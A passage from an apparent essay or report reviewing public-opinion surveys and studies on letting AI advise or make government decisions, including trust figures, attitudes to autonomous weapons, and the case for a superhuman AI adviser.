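Support for algorithms in parliament looks higher. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) found that 51 per cent of Europeans surveyed favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 31 per cent in Britain. NBC Washington gives the sample as 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 in each, so the national figures could be off by about six percentage points. In IE University's 2019 survey, one in four Europeans preferred AI to make important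 decisions about running their country. The questions differed, so the two results do not show that support doubled.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked people in the organisation's mostly rich member countries how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six good outcomes.

| Survey | Question | Result |
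|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Prefer AI to make important national decisions? | 25% of Europeans |
| IE University, 2021 | Give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm? | In favour: 51% in Europe, 40% in the US, 75% in China |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Trust to act in your best interests? | Chatbot 58%, elected officials 28% |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Could AI decide better for you than representatives? | 38% agree |
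| OECD, 2025 | Confident that government AI will bring better services? | 43% |
| OECD, 2025 | Confident that humans will keep the final say in critical areas? | 37%, with 36% not confident |
| OECD, 2025 | Confident of none of the six outcomes? | 35% |

People are less willing to accept AI in weapons. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries at the end of 2020, commissioned by a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, 61 per cent opposed letting such weapons select and kill targets. Two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said the weapons would be unaccountable. These objections would remain even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Governments' pledges to keep people in control of nuclear launches seem consistent with this opinion, though the poll was not about nuclear weapons.

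### Why the answers vary

People can trust a chatbot to be helpful without consenting to its rule. In the Global Dialogues round that produced the 58 and 38 per cent figures, at least 20 per cent of participants must have trusted their chatbot without agreeing that AI would decide better than their representatives. Family doctors scored higher on trust than chatbots, but that isn't taken as evidence that people want doctors to govern them.

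AI also benefits from comparison with unpopular politicians. If 58 per cent of people trusted elected officials, the same level of trust in chatbots would not make headlines. But the OECD found that people who distrust their government are less optimistic about its use of AI than people who trust it. People may like the idea of an algorithm replacing politicians and still feel threatened by politicians using one.

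The wording of the question also matters. The IE University survey described an algorithm that would maximise each person's interests, and the report does not show a neutral answer option. In the same survey, only 15 per cent of Europeans would rather have a robot than a human drive them home, and 8 per cent would rather have one carry out a medical test. People who would give a machine a seat in parliament but would not let one drive them home may be expressing dissatisfaction with parliament more than a wish to be governed by AI.

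Support for AI is higher when people stay in charge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people consistently saw decisions made entirely by AI as illegitimate, but objected less when AI supported human officials. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest.

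Elections are a harder test than surveys, and AI candidates have done badly in them. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, a candidate campaigned as an "AI mayor". The campaign attracted worldwide attention, but its support fell at later elections, and it won 516 votes in 2022.

### Macias's prediction

Nobody has lived under a superhuman adviser, so current opinion cannot refute Macias. People might come to accept one that had prevented wars and made them richer, and younger Europeans are more open to the idea than older ones. But familiarity does not always bring trust. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in AI was declining in the United States as its use rose.

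The weakest of Macias's reasons is that an AI would have no group of its own to favour, because people also consider who owns it. In the Global Dialogues, 55 per cent trusted chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. In a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that in spring 2025 a median of 55 per cent across 25 countries trusted their own government to regulate AI. The share ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. Many people would be suspicious from the start of an adviser that belonged to one company or one country.

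His other reasons concern ability, but people also judge decisions by the process that produced them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) showed 181 people decisions that went against their stated preferences. Exploring a display of other people's experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, made participants more likely to see the process as legitimate. The AI helped by showing them why their fellow citizens disagreed, rather than by being wiser than they were.

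Macias also expects countries that follow a superhuman adviser to gain a decisive advantage over the rest. If so, governments may adopt one whether or not the public accepts it. In September 2025 Albania's government made a chatbot called Diella a minister, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). Albanians did not elect it, and a government under pressure from a rival with better advice would have even less reason to wait for a vote.
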